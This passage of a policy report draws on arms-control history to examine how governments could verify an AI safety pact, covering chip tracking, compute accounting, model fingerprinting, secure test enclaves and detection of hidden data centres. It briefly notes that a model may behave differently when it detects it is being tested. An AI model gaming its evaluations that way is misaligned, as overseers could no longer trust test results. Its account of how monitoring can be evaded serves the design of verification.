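The cheater also risks losing the benefits of the deal, worth 10 units. It loses them if inspectors catch it or if it succeeds, because the other state then learns of the weapon. If the monthly chance of detection before success is p, the expected loss is 10 × (0.01 + 0.99p). This equals the gain from cheating when p is about 4 per cent. If the state could arm twice as fast, raising its monthly chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent, p would have to be about 9 per cent, so fast-moving technologies need closer monitoring.

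The security requirement limits openness. Inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than this limit allows, no agreement is possible.

Coe and Vaynman support the argument with cases from three periods:

- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Most of the sites it blocked were Saddam Hussein's palaces or belonged to the office that handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.
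- **The great powers between the world wars.** They limited battleships, which took years to build in the open, and relied on spies and press reports to check. They reached no agreement on land and air forces, which would have required inspections. The British navy feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen.
- **The Cold War.** The United States first proposed INF inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not accept them itself. Agreement became possible after it proposed narrower inspections and Soviet leaders decided that their military was resisting mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

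The evidence that governments worried about the trade-off is strong because much of it comes from their own records, but it is harder to show that the trade-off decided the outcome. The INF case also suggests that the severity of the trade-off depends partly on who is judging it, since the Soviet Union changed its mind under new leaders. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change can make rivals willing to sign arms agreements, some with intensive verification.

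Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that monitoring can miss a violation but never reports one that did not happen. They say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that a high rate would make a deal harder to sustain. This limitation matters for AI because a compliant AI system can easily fail a test by chance, whereas a missile inspection checks only whether a missile is in its canister.

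They suggest a trusted third party could ease the trade-off by reporting only whether a state complies. Better sensors could also help by reducing the need for inspectors. Open societies are easier to monitor from outside, which would put the United States at a disadvantage with China unless inspections compensated for it.

### Telling military from civilian use

Vaynman and Volpe ask why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. They rate each technology on how easily an observer can tell its military and civilian uses apart and on how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used. The study covers 24 weapons technologies, counted as 29 cases because some changed category over time.

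| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognize** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognize** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, often with close inspections of a narrow activity | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and drones. Almost no agreements |

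Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems.

Their best evidence comes from technologies that changed category. In the 1960s, US intelligence could easily tell what Soviet satellites were for, and the two countries banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both countries' armed forces relied heavily on space. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. In one, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, and US negotiators struggled to find a way to prove it was not a weapon.

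A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, when military and civilian rockets shared launch sites and boosters, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on limits in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman attribute that success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe instead emphasize that military missiles had moved into silos and no longer looked like space rockets. Both changes happened within a few years, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The answer matters for AI because researchers can work on better monitoring tools, but military and civilian AI may never become distinct.

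### What carries over to AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable". Military and civilian systems will probably look alike unless inspectors can study their inner workings, and AI is spreading through both the armed forces and the economy. But this is a forecast, since AI was not among the 29 cases they studied. They also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, and AI would often belong in that group.

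The forecast also concerns limits on military AI, whereas a safety agreement might not need to separate military from civilian use. If developers had to test every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would only need to know how much compute a developer had used and whether it had run the tests. But the rule would also cover military models, which neither government would want to show to inspectors. If the agreement exempted those models, inspectors would again have to tell military from civilian use, because a government could call any secret training run military.

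AI's wide use is harder to avoid. One data centre may serve hospitals, banks and intelligence agencies, so an inspector checking a single training run could learn about all of them. Governments could reduce this risk by training frontier models in separate buildings, much as nuclear plants stand apart from other industry.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic than Vaynman and Volpe about civilian AI. They judge that governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious work on new monitoring tools. Even then, they expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons, so they share much of Vaynman and Volpe's pessimism about military systems. The two groups disagree mainly about whether technology can prove compliance without giving access to secrets.

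| Treaty method | Possible use for AI | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint trial of instruments | Both governments test the same model | Yes, although capability has no physical unit |
| Declared lists | Each government lists large data centres and their chips | Largely; small or rented sites are easier to miss |
| Monitoring at factory gates | Inspectors track chips as they leave factories | For chips, but a model can leave over a network |
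| An instrument with one agreed question | A device reports only whether training exceeded a threshold | In principle, if engineers can make it secure |
| A yearly quota of random inspections | Inspectors choose which training records to check | Partly, because one missed model may matter more than one missed missile |
| Managed access | A company hides customer data and unrelated research | Partly, because testers still need access to the model |
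| A joint inspection agency | US and Chinese specialists inspect together | More easily for partners than for rivals |

Slow negotiation would be a problem for all of these methods. Fujimoto and Benz note that negotiations are slow while AI changes quickly, and that private companies, not governments, lead its development. The INF talks began in 1980 and ended in 1987. An AI treaty negotiated at that pace could be obsolete before it took effect, which strengthens the case for letting a technical body update its terms.

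Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments could regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, two countries might ban AI-run attacks on each other's hospitals without inspecting the models that could carry them out. Such a rule is easier to check, but a government can respond only after an attack has happened.

### What happened when a party cheated

The main sanction in these treaties was that the injured party could withdraw and build the banned weapons itself. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew, which ended the treaty. The treaties did not provide for tariffs or other trade penalties. In 2017 the US Commerce Department did restrict exports to two Russian companies involved with the disputed missile, but it acted under US law, and Russia did not give up the missile.

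The delay fits a criticism by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which argues that Washington tends to avoid serious action against violations to protect the arms control process. This reluctance is understandable because withdrawing from a treaty ends the limits on both sides. A government that prefers a flawed treaty to none can do little about a minor breach. A tariff would give it a smaller penalty than withdrawal.

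The threat of losing trade benefits could also make up for imperfect inspections. In the example above, the state that could arm twice as fast needed to face a 9 per cent chance of detection each month. If it also stood to lose trade benefits worth another 10 units, a monthly chance of about 4 per cent would be enough, provided the other government withdrew those benefits.

The threat to withdraw would be especially weak in an agreement on testing AI models. A country can respond to a broken missile treaty by threatening the violator with new missiles. But if China stopped testing its AI models, the United States would gain little by releasing untested models too, since Americans would be among the first to use them.

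## How could one government check another's AI commitments?

If a government's inspectors could enter another country's data centres, they could already count the AI chips there. But they could not yet reliably verify what those chips had computed without seeing secrets the other country would want to protect. Most of the tools that might solve this problem need several more years of work, and even with them a government might miss a well-hidden data centre.

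Suppose the United States and China agree that no training run may go past 10²⁶ FLOP until the developer has given the model an agreed safety test. Each country would declare its data centres and chips, and inspectors would confirm the count. They would then have to establish what the chips had been used for, test the declared model and look for undeclared sites.

### The size of a covered training run

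An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. During training, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is more realistic. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one chip about 2.9 million days, so finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 chips.

These chips would also need a lot of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so 32,000 would draw about 32 MW. Both figures change with the developer's choices and with the threshold:

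| Training run | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at one site | 32,000 | 32 MW |
| The same run over a year | 7,900 | 8 MW |
| The same run in 90 days on newer chips | 6,400 | 13 MW |
| The same run in 90 days, split between seven sites | 4,600 per site | 4.6 MW per site |
| 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days at one site | 320 | 0.3 MW |

The row for newer chips assumes that each does five times the work of an H100 for twice the power. The 10²⁴ FLOP threshold comes from a draft agreement on superintelligence, which has the strictest limit of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

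In distributed training, data centres at different sites train the same model and exchange updates over a network. It is unclear how well this will work for the largest models, but Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will lose little efficiency by doing it. If they are right, inspectors would have to cover many ordinary-looking data centres as well as the few giant ones.

### Declaring and counting the chips

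Each government would first list its data centres, with the number and type of chips in each. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left unnoticed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments could do this immediately. The obstacle is political, because the host has to let foreign inspectors in.

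Sales records would help inspectors spot a false declaration, though they are much better evidence of who owns chips than of where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large facilities.

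Inspectors could also use component sales to estimate how many AI chips should have been declared. For example, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If each chip used six stacks of this memory and the companies had sold 6 million stacks to chipmakers, about a million chips should appear in the declarations. Inspectors would need an explanation for any large shortfall.

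This method works only if every important supplier discloses its production records. A pact between the United States and China would require records from Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC, whose production figures Beijing may consider sensitive. The United States would have the same difficulty if it asked Taiwan to share TSMC's records with China.

Smuggled chips are another problem, because an honest Chinese declaration would have to include them and so expose their owners to US penalties. The office of US Senator Mike Rounds says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with more than $100 million in transactions (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, although Congress might object to forgiving the smugglers.

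### Checking a chip's location remotely

A government can check roughly where a chip is by measuring how quickly it replies to a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. It could be in southern Malaysia but not in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can also cause a delay.

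Each chip signs its answer with a secret digital key so the server can verify that the right chip replied. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats protecting this key as the main security problem and concludes that chips probably need better protection against tampering.

Nvidia already offers a version of this technology. Its Fleet Intelligence software estimates a chip's position from operating data and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that customers install the software themselves and that Nvidia cannot use it to switch off a chip. The software was voluntary at launch, so a smuggler could decline to install it.

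On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software at non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out computing power for AI. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the two newest supported generations of chips can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for refusing to comply.

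Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is only about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million in Epoch's count. The software also sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. That may suit US export officials, but China would hardly let a US company judge its compliance. A joint agreement would need software that both governments had examined and servers that neither controlled alone.

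Location also does not show who is using a chip, or whether it is training a model that nobody has declared.

### The US Chip Security Act

US law may soon require location checks for advanced US chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a tracking or inventory system to help prevent the chips from being diverted to countries such as China. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

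By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding it to the annual defence bill. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) cites unnamed sources who said this was the last approval the negotiators needed. Congress still had to publish the final text and vote on it. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the Act has a good chance of passing with it.

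Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in the House in June, is a detailed version that may differ from the final text. It would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to issue the requirement. The department could choose between several methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, statements from a trusted company that it still controls the chips, and location checks by signal. The law could not be used to demand a remote "kill switch" or physical changes to the hardware for location checks. The department could waive the rules in some cases, such as when they unduly burdened US competitiveness and conflicted with national security.

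The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives responded in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. Still, its decision to make its own tracking software compulsory for some customers suggests that basic tracking is feasible.

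The quality of the checks would depend on the rules the department wrote. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the wording does allow audits with long notice. The department could address this by requiring surprise visits.

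The Act would be of limited use in verifying a pact with China because Huizenga's text exempts chips inside the United States. It would help Washington track chips abroad but give other governments no information about American data centres. The text also calls for the department to consider more flexible export rules for countries whose chips have security mechanisms. That would offer a trade benefit in return for verification, but for meeting a security condition rather than a safety commitment.

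### Confirming what the chips did

Once inspectors know how many chips a data centre has, they can calculate how much work it could have done in a given period. A site with 100,000 chips has 9 million chip-days in 90 days, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million. If the operator can account for more than 68 per cent of the chip time, the remainder is too small for a secret run of that size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this method compute accounting.

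Distributed training greatly reduces how much computing time each site can leave unexplained, because unexplained time at many sites could add up to one large run. A country with 5 million chips has 450 million chip-days in 90 days, and its operators would together have to account for about 99.4 per cent of them. Inspectors would therefore need very reliable evidence of what each data centre did.

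Billing records are the easiest evidence to obtain. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 hardware-based methods by how close they are to use, notes that cloud companies already record which chips their customers use, for how long, and how much power and network capacity they need. The records do not cover companies that run their own chips, and an operator could alter them to cheat.

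Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether chips are training a model. Ansari cites programs that recognized AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work. Even 95 per cent accuracy would cause many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were large training runs, and a program misclassified 5 per cent of the training runs and 5 per cent of the other jobs, it would flag nine or ten training runs and about 50 harmless jobs. Inspectors could use the results to decide which jobs to examine, but a government could not fairly restore a tariff just because a program flagged a job.

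For network monitoring, inspectors could use devices called network taps to intercept the traffic between chips and check it against the declared work. Chips training a model together have to exchange corrections to its weights. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per correction, a full exchange without compression is about two terabytes, while the text of a chatbot's reply is only a few kilobytes.

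Inspectors could instead limit the traffic between groups of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow connections to the outside. The group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently take part in a larger training run. This would probably need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. It would become less effective if developers found ways to train large models with much less communication between groups.

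To check a training run in detail, inspectors could repeat parts of it. The developer would save a copy of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, rerun them with the same code and data, and check whether the results matched the saved copies. If the run had 10,000 intervals and the developer had misreported 1 per cent of them, a sample of 300 would include at least one false interval about 95 per cent of the time. Repeating 300 intervals would take 3 per cent of the original compute, or about 1,000 chips for 90 days.

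Both countries would have to trust the data centre that did the reruns not to leak the model, code or data. They would also have to agree on how much the results could differ, because small rounding differences can change the outcome of an honest rerun. A successful rerun would show that the declared work took place, but inspectors would still need a full account of the chip time to rule out undeclared work.

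The most direct evidence would come from a counter inside each chip. The H100 already counts its operations, but those counters are meant for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone who wants to cheat. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would be harder to defeat, because it would place a secure processor between the chip and the outside world, in a case that could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it.

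### Testing the declared model

In the example, the developer has to test the model when training reaches 10²⁶ FLOP. Inspectors need to know they are testing this model and not a weaker one that is more likely to pass. They could compare digital fingerprints, short codes that a program calculates from all of a model's weights. Changing even one weight changes the code. If the model in the test and the saved copy from the training run have the same fingerprint, they are the same model.

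The developer will not want to hand over the model's weights, and the other government may not want to reveal its test questions. Confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips, could protect both by creating a sealed area that runs only approved code and keeps outsiders from seeing the data inside. Both governments would approve the testing program beforehand. The developer would then load the model, the other government would load the questions, and the chip would release only the result.

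*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects basic versions of this method to be available soon but warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. A state that hosts the test could take the chip apart in its own building. Chinese officials would also have to trust a chip designed in the United States. Harack and colleagues suggest a data centre that both countries have verified, where they could run such tests without exposing private data.

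Securing a test would show that the result came from the right model, but it would not make a poor test more informative or stop a model from behaving differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Looking for undeclared sites

The methods described so far apply only to chips that inspectors know about. To find others, a government could search satellite images for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual for a building of its size. Smaller sites are harder to spot. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and a site with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

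Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW. Their main evidence is a single program that detected every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. If the 10 MW threshold is about right, satellites would detect the 32 MW site in the example but could miss all seven smaller sites that shared the same run.

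Electricity records can also reveal a site, because a data centre uses a lot of power day and night. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too, so inspectors would need other evidence to tell them apart. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training. The initial list of sites to check would at least be manageable, since one estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though this is probably an undercount.

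A government that hid a site would be much harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the 32,000 chips in the example. They estimate from ownership records that about a million chips worldwide may be unaccounted for. If one party could gather them all, it would have enough for about 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, though there is no evidence that anyone has done so.

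Tracking chips from the factory would therefore be more reliable than searching for buildings later. If inspectors followed every new chip to a monitored site, they would need to find only the chips that had disappeared before the agreement began. Those older chips would gradually become less useful as they broke down and better ones replaced them.

People who work at a secret site could report it. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines from chip-smuggling cases, but the House still had to approve it. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) points to a similar programme at the SEC, the US financial regulator, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For an international agreement, he suggests that asylum for whistleblowers and their families could matter as well as money.

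The chance that someone reports a secret site depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 63 per cent with 500 people and less than 10 per cent with 50. Secret projects could need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the work, which would make whistleblowing a weaker check. It would probably also work less well in China than in the United States, because Chinese employees who reported their own government would take a much greater personal risk.

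Inspectors could also interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at chemical plants. Intelligence agencies could intercept messages and look for secret purchases or unusual hiring. They may be reluctant to publish such evidence because it could expose their sources. This would be awkward in a trade agreement, where the accused government would expect to see the evidence before it lost a tariff cut.

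### How soon the missing tools could be ready

The most complete design is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper led by researchers at RAND, a US research organization. It combines six layers of evidence:

- security features inside AI chips
- network taps between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
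- national intelligence

Each layer is meant to work on its own if fully developed, so a violator would have to defeat all six. If each layer had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation and their failures were unrelated, the six together would catch it about 95 per cent of the time. The three layers that rely on people, which are the closest to being ready, would catch it about 78 per cent of the time. In practice, their failures would often be related. For example, a small, loyal team in an isolated building could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence agencies all at once.

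The paper expresses optimism that engineers could eventually build all six layers, because it offers a plausible answer to every problem it identifies. But it predicts that states could get around the three technical layers until substantial further research is done. Many of the tools have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

Harack and colleagues estimate that checking what data centres compute would take about five years of serious work. Their estimate rests on four pessimistic assumptions, including rapid improvements in training methods and the use of AI for military and intelligence secrets. Under easier conditions, governments might need less time. They consider agreements to pool AI resources for a common goal already verifiable, because the partners can watch how a shared institution uses what they contribute.

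Ansari is more cautious about tools inside the chips. He cites an estimate that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure counter, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. If they began at the end of 2026, the counters would be in wide use between 2032 and the end of 2034. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests an option that might be faster. Engineers could probably design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, though that estimate excludes the time needed to install it in millions of machines.

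| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and cameras | How many chips a declared site has | Ready, if the host allows access | Inspectors may see other secrets |
| Sales and factory records | Who received the chips | Ready, if suppliers cooperate | Smuggling and missing records |
| Location checks by signal | Roughly where a chip is | In limited use; needs stronger security | Do not show who uses the chip |
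| Satellites and power records | Large data centres | Ready above about 10 MW | Small or hidden sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any violation that staff know about | Ready | Loyal or frightened staff |
| Limits on network traffic | That a group of chips cannot join a large run | Small changes to existing technology | New training methods that need less communication |
| Repeating parts of a run | That the declared work took place | Needs a data centre both sides trust | Does not reveal other work |
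| Confidential computing | A test result for a particular model | Basic versions exist | Attacks by a well-resourced state |
| Secure counters in or beside chips | How many operations the chips performed | Years of development and installation | Both sides must trust the design |

How much verification technology still has to be developed depends partly on how much access each country allows. Inspectors who could read a developer's code and question its staff would need fewer special devices. The new hardware would mainly let governments get the same assurance without revealing their secrets, and a pact between the United States and China would probably have to protect those secrets.

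The delay could also make the task harder, because training keeps getting more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, by mid-2032 inspectors would have to find sites with about 700 H100s instead of 32,000. Ansari adds that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated over the same period, which would leave more factories to monitor.

### What a count of chips would miss

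An agreement on large training runs would not cover research into better training methods, much of which needs few chips. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Eight of these chips would need about four days to perform 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold in the example. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small.

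Research is easier to detect when developers test an idea at large scale, and they often have to, because many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Also, probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on their work. For example, inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as US nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. Companies could register experiments in advance, or an AI system could read their code and report only possible violations.

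Some of these methods are not ready, and many would intrude on lawful research. Scher says some may prove undesirable on closer inspection. A first agreement tied to trade would do better not to restrict research, and to lower its compute threshold as published methods improve. The threshold would not account for secret improvements, but no government would lose a tariff cut over a dispute about what counted as forbidden research.

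Inspectors also cannot find or count every copy of an open-weight model, and a developer could train one further. If a developer added 10²⁵ FLOP of training to an open model that had taken 9.5 × 10²⁵, the new training would be far below the threshold, but the total of 1.05 × 10²⁶ would exceed it. The agreement could count the earlier training too, but inspectors would then have to establish which model the developer had started from.

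Finally, a count of training compute does not show how people use a finished model. A developer could give the model better tools or remove its safeguards after it was tested. To monitor all use, inspectors would have to ensure that the weights never left a closely watched data centre. It would be easier to require developers to report significant changes and to have inspectors compare the fingerprint of the model in use with that of the tested model. A different fingerprint would show that the model had changed, though inspectors would have to test it again to find out whether the change was dangerous.

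## What happened when trade deals set numerical targets?

Two US trade deals with numerical targets had opposite results. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan for a 20 per cent foreign share of the Japanese chip market. Foreign companies reached that share about a year late, after US tariffs and a long argument over whether Japan had promised it. In 2020 China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of US exports over two years but bought none of the extra amount, and the United States has not penalized it. Both targets depended on buyers whom the governments only partly controlled. An AI benchmark would work better if it measured steps that a government can order, such as a test before release.

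### The side letter of 1986

US chipmakers' share of the market for DRAMs, the memory chips used in computers, fell from 70 to 20 per cent between 1978 and 1986, while Japanese companies' share rose to about 75 per cent. *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict* (Irwin, 1996) describes how the US companies asked their government for help. They had over 83 per cent of chip sales at home and 55 per cent in Europe but only 11 per cent in Japan, and inferred that Japan's market was closed. Irwin points out that the figures also fit a simpler explanation, that US and Japanese producers each dominated their own market.

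The companies filed their complaint under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government investigate unfair foreign practices and respond with tariffs. Japan settled to avoid penalties, agreeing to stop its companies from dumping chips (selling them abroad below cost) and to help foreign companies sell more in Japan. The *Memorandum on the Japan-United States Semiconductor Trade Agreement* (Reagan, 1986) suspended the Section 301 case only for as long as Japan fulfilled the agreement's "objectives and commitments".

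The published 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement contained no sales volume or market share (Los Angeles Times, 1986). But in a secret side letter, Japan's government "recognizes the U.S. semiconductor industry's expectation" that foreign companies' sales would grow to slightly above 20 per cent of the Japanese market in five years (The World and Japan Database, *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter*, 1986). US-based companies then held 8.1 per cent (Los Angeles Times, *Pact With Japan*, 1986).

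Some US supporters of the agreement read the letter as a guarantee that justified sanctions if Japan missed the figure. The Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire* rejects that reading. The wording supports the paper, because Japan said only that it considered the increase possible and would welcome it. The letter also made the result depend on competition, the foreign companies' sales efforts and Japanese buyers. The government's only definite promises were to encourage purchases and to help set up an organization to assist foreign sellers. Officials could easily have checked whether it kept both promises, but keeping them would not have guaranteed any sales.

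### Two ways to count the same chips

The two governments also calculated the share differently. During the talks on renewing the agreement, Tech Monitor reported that foreign companies had 19 per cent of the market by Japan's count and 13 per cent by the US count. Japan included the chips that IBM shipped to its Japanese subsidiary, and the United States left out transfers within a company.

A fairly small amount of internal trade can produce this gap. Suppose Japanese customers bought $100 of chips, including $13 from foreign companies. If officials add $7.40 of internal shipments to both figures, the foreign share becomes $20.40 out of $107.40, or 19 per cent. Japan's figure would then be close to the target, while the US figure of 13 per cent would be more than a third below it.

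The side letter referred to "sales" by foreign-owned companies but did not specify whether a transfer from IBM to IBM Japan was a sale. An AI agreement could easily leave a similar gap. If developers had to test every model before "release", one government might count a model as released when only the developer's own staff used it, and the other might not. Negotiators would need to settle such cases before tariffs depended on them.

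### The 1987 tariffs and the GATT ruling

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had to carry out the agreement without direct control of the chip industry. To raise export prices, it told companies to produce less. It had no legal power to enforce these instructions, although companies that ignored them risked delays to their export licences. To raise the market share of foreign chips, it could only survey companies' purchasing plans and urge them to buy more. Irwin says US negotiators had mistakenly seen implementation as a minor concern.

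In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports. In a statement published by The American Presidency Project, he blamed "Japan's inability to enforce" the provisions on dumping and market access. The tariffs came seven months after the two governments signed the agreement and more than four years before the side letter's deadline, so Reagan was punishing slow progress.

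The penalty may have helped MITI. Irwin cites reports that the ministry was secretly pleased because the tariffs showed Japanese companies that they should follow its instructions. Foreign pressure can strengthen the officials who want to comply, but it is crude, since the companies that pay the tariff may not be the ones that refused to cooperate.

The price provisions hurt people outside the deal. The European Community complained to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled that Japan's monitoring of export prices to third countries violated trade rules, which ended that provision. The ruling did not cover the market-share target. A bilateral AI agreement could face the same problem if it restricted what the two parties sold to other countries.

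US computer manufacturers also objected, because memory chips had become much more expensive. According to some reports, Japanese companies made $1.2 billion in profit on a single type of DRAM in 1988. The computer companies founded their own lobby group in 1989, and the governments dropped the remaining price provisions when they renewed the agreement in 1991.

### How the foreign share reached 20.2 per cent

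Tech Monitor reported that before the renewal, Japan was prepared to accept a 20 per cent target if it did not have to guarantee it and if Washington lifted the tariffs still covering $165 million of goods. Under the 1991 agreement, the deadline moved to the end of 1992 and the figure was "neither a guarantee, a ceiling, nor a floor". The computer companies had not opposed a target as long as missing it brought no sanctions.

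Almost nobody expected Japan to meet the new deadline, but the foreign share reached 20.2 per cent in the last quarter of 1992. Observers disagree about why:

- **Government pressure.** Irwin thinks that MITI's pressure on buyers probably contributed. Even before the renewal, Japanese officials or executives privately accepted that the share would have been lower without the agreement, according to Tech Monitor.
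- **More effort by US companies.** Irwin also credits their greater presence in Japan. Bartl, in *The 1991 U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement*, similarly argues that success depended partly on whether US companies could supply chips that Japanese customers wanted.
- **A change in demand.** Japanese manufacturers may have needed more microprocessors, which US companies were better at making. Irwin finds little evidence that this explains the rise.

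The share passed 20 per cent in the final quarter before the deadline, which is consistent with government pressure having raised it. But US companies could also have increased their efforts as the deadline approached. The result also does not show that tariffs work, because the share kept rising after the 1991 text had made the figure a target that was not guaranteed.

The choice of period also mattered because the share later fluctuated. The average for all of 1992 would probably have been below 20 per cent. Similarly, if an AI agreement measured compliance only at the end of each year, a government could neglect its duties for months and then rush to comply before the deadline.

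### China's promise to buy another $200 billion

The US-China Phase One agreement of January 2020 was worded much more firmly. It said China "shall ensure" that it made the agreed purchases, according to White & Case's *United States and China Sign "Phase One" Trade Agreement*. Over 2020 and 2021, China was to buy a total of $200 billion more than if it had kept buying at the 2017 level. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) breaks this down into $77.7 billion of manufactured goods, $52.4 billion of energy, $37.9 billion of services and $32 billion of farm products.

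Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tracked the results. China needed to buy $502.4 billion of the listed goods and services in total, but US exports came to $288.8 billion, or 57 per cent of the target, according to the institute's data reported in The Jakarta Post (2022).

This percentage makes the result look better than it was. If China had simply repeated its 2017 purchases in both years, it would have bought $302.4 billion and scored 60 per cent. It bought about $14 billion less. An AI benchmark can mislead in the same way if it ignores the starting level. Suppose a country already tests 60 per cent of its frontier models and promises to test all of them. A later score of 57 per cent would mean that testing had declined, even though it might suggest that the country was more than halfway to keeping its promise.

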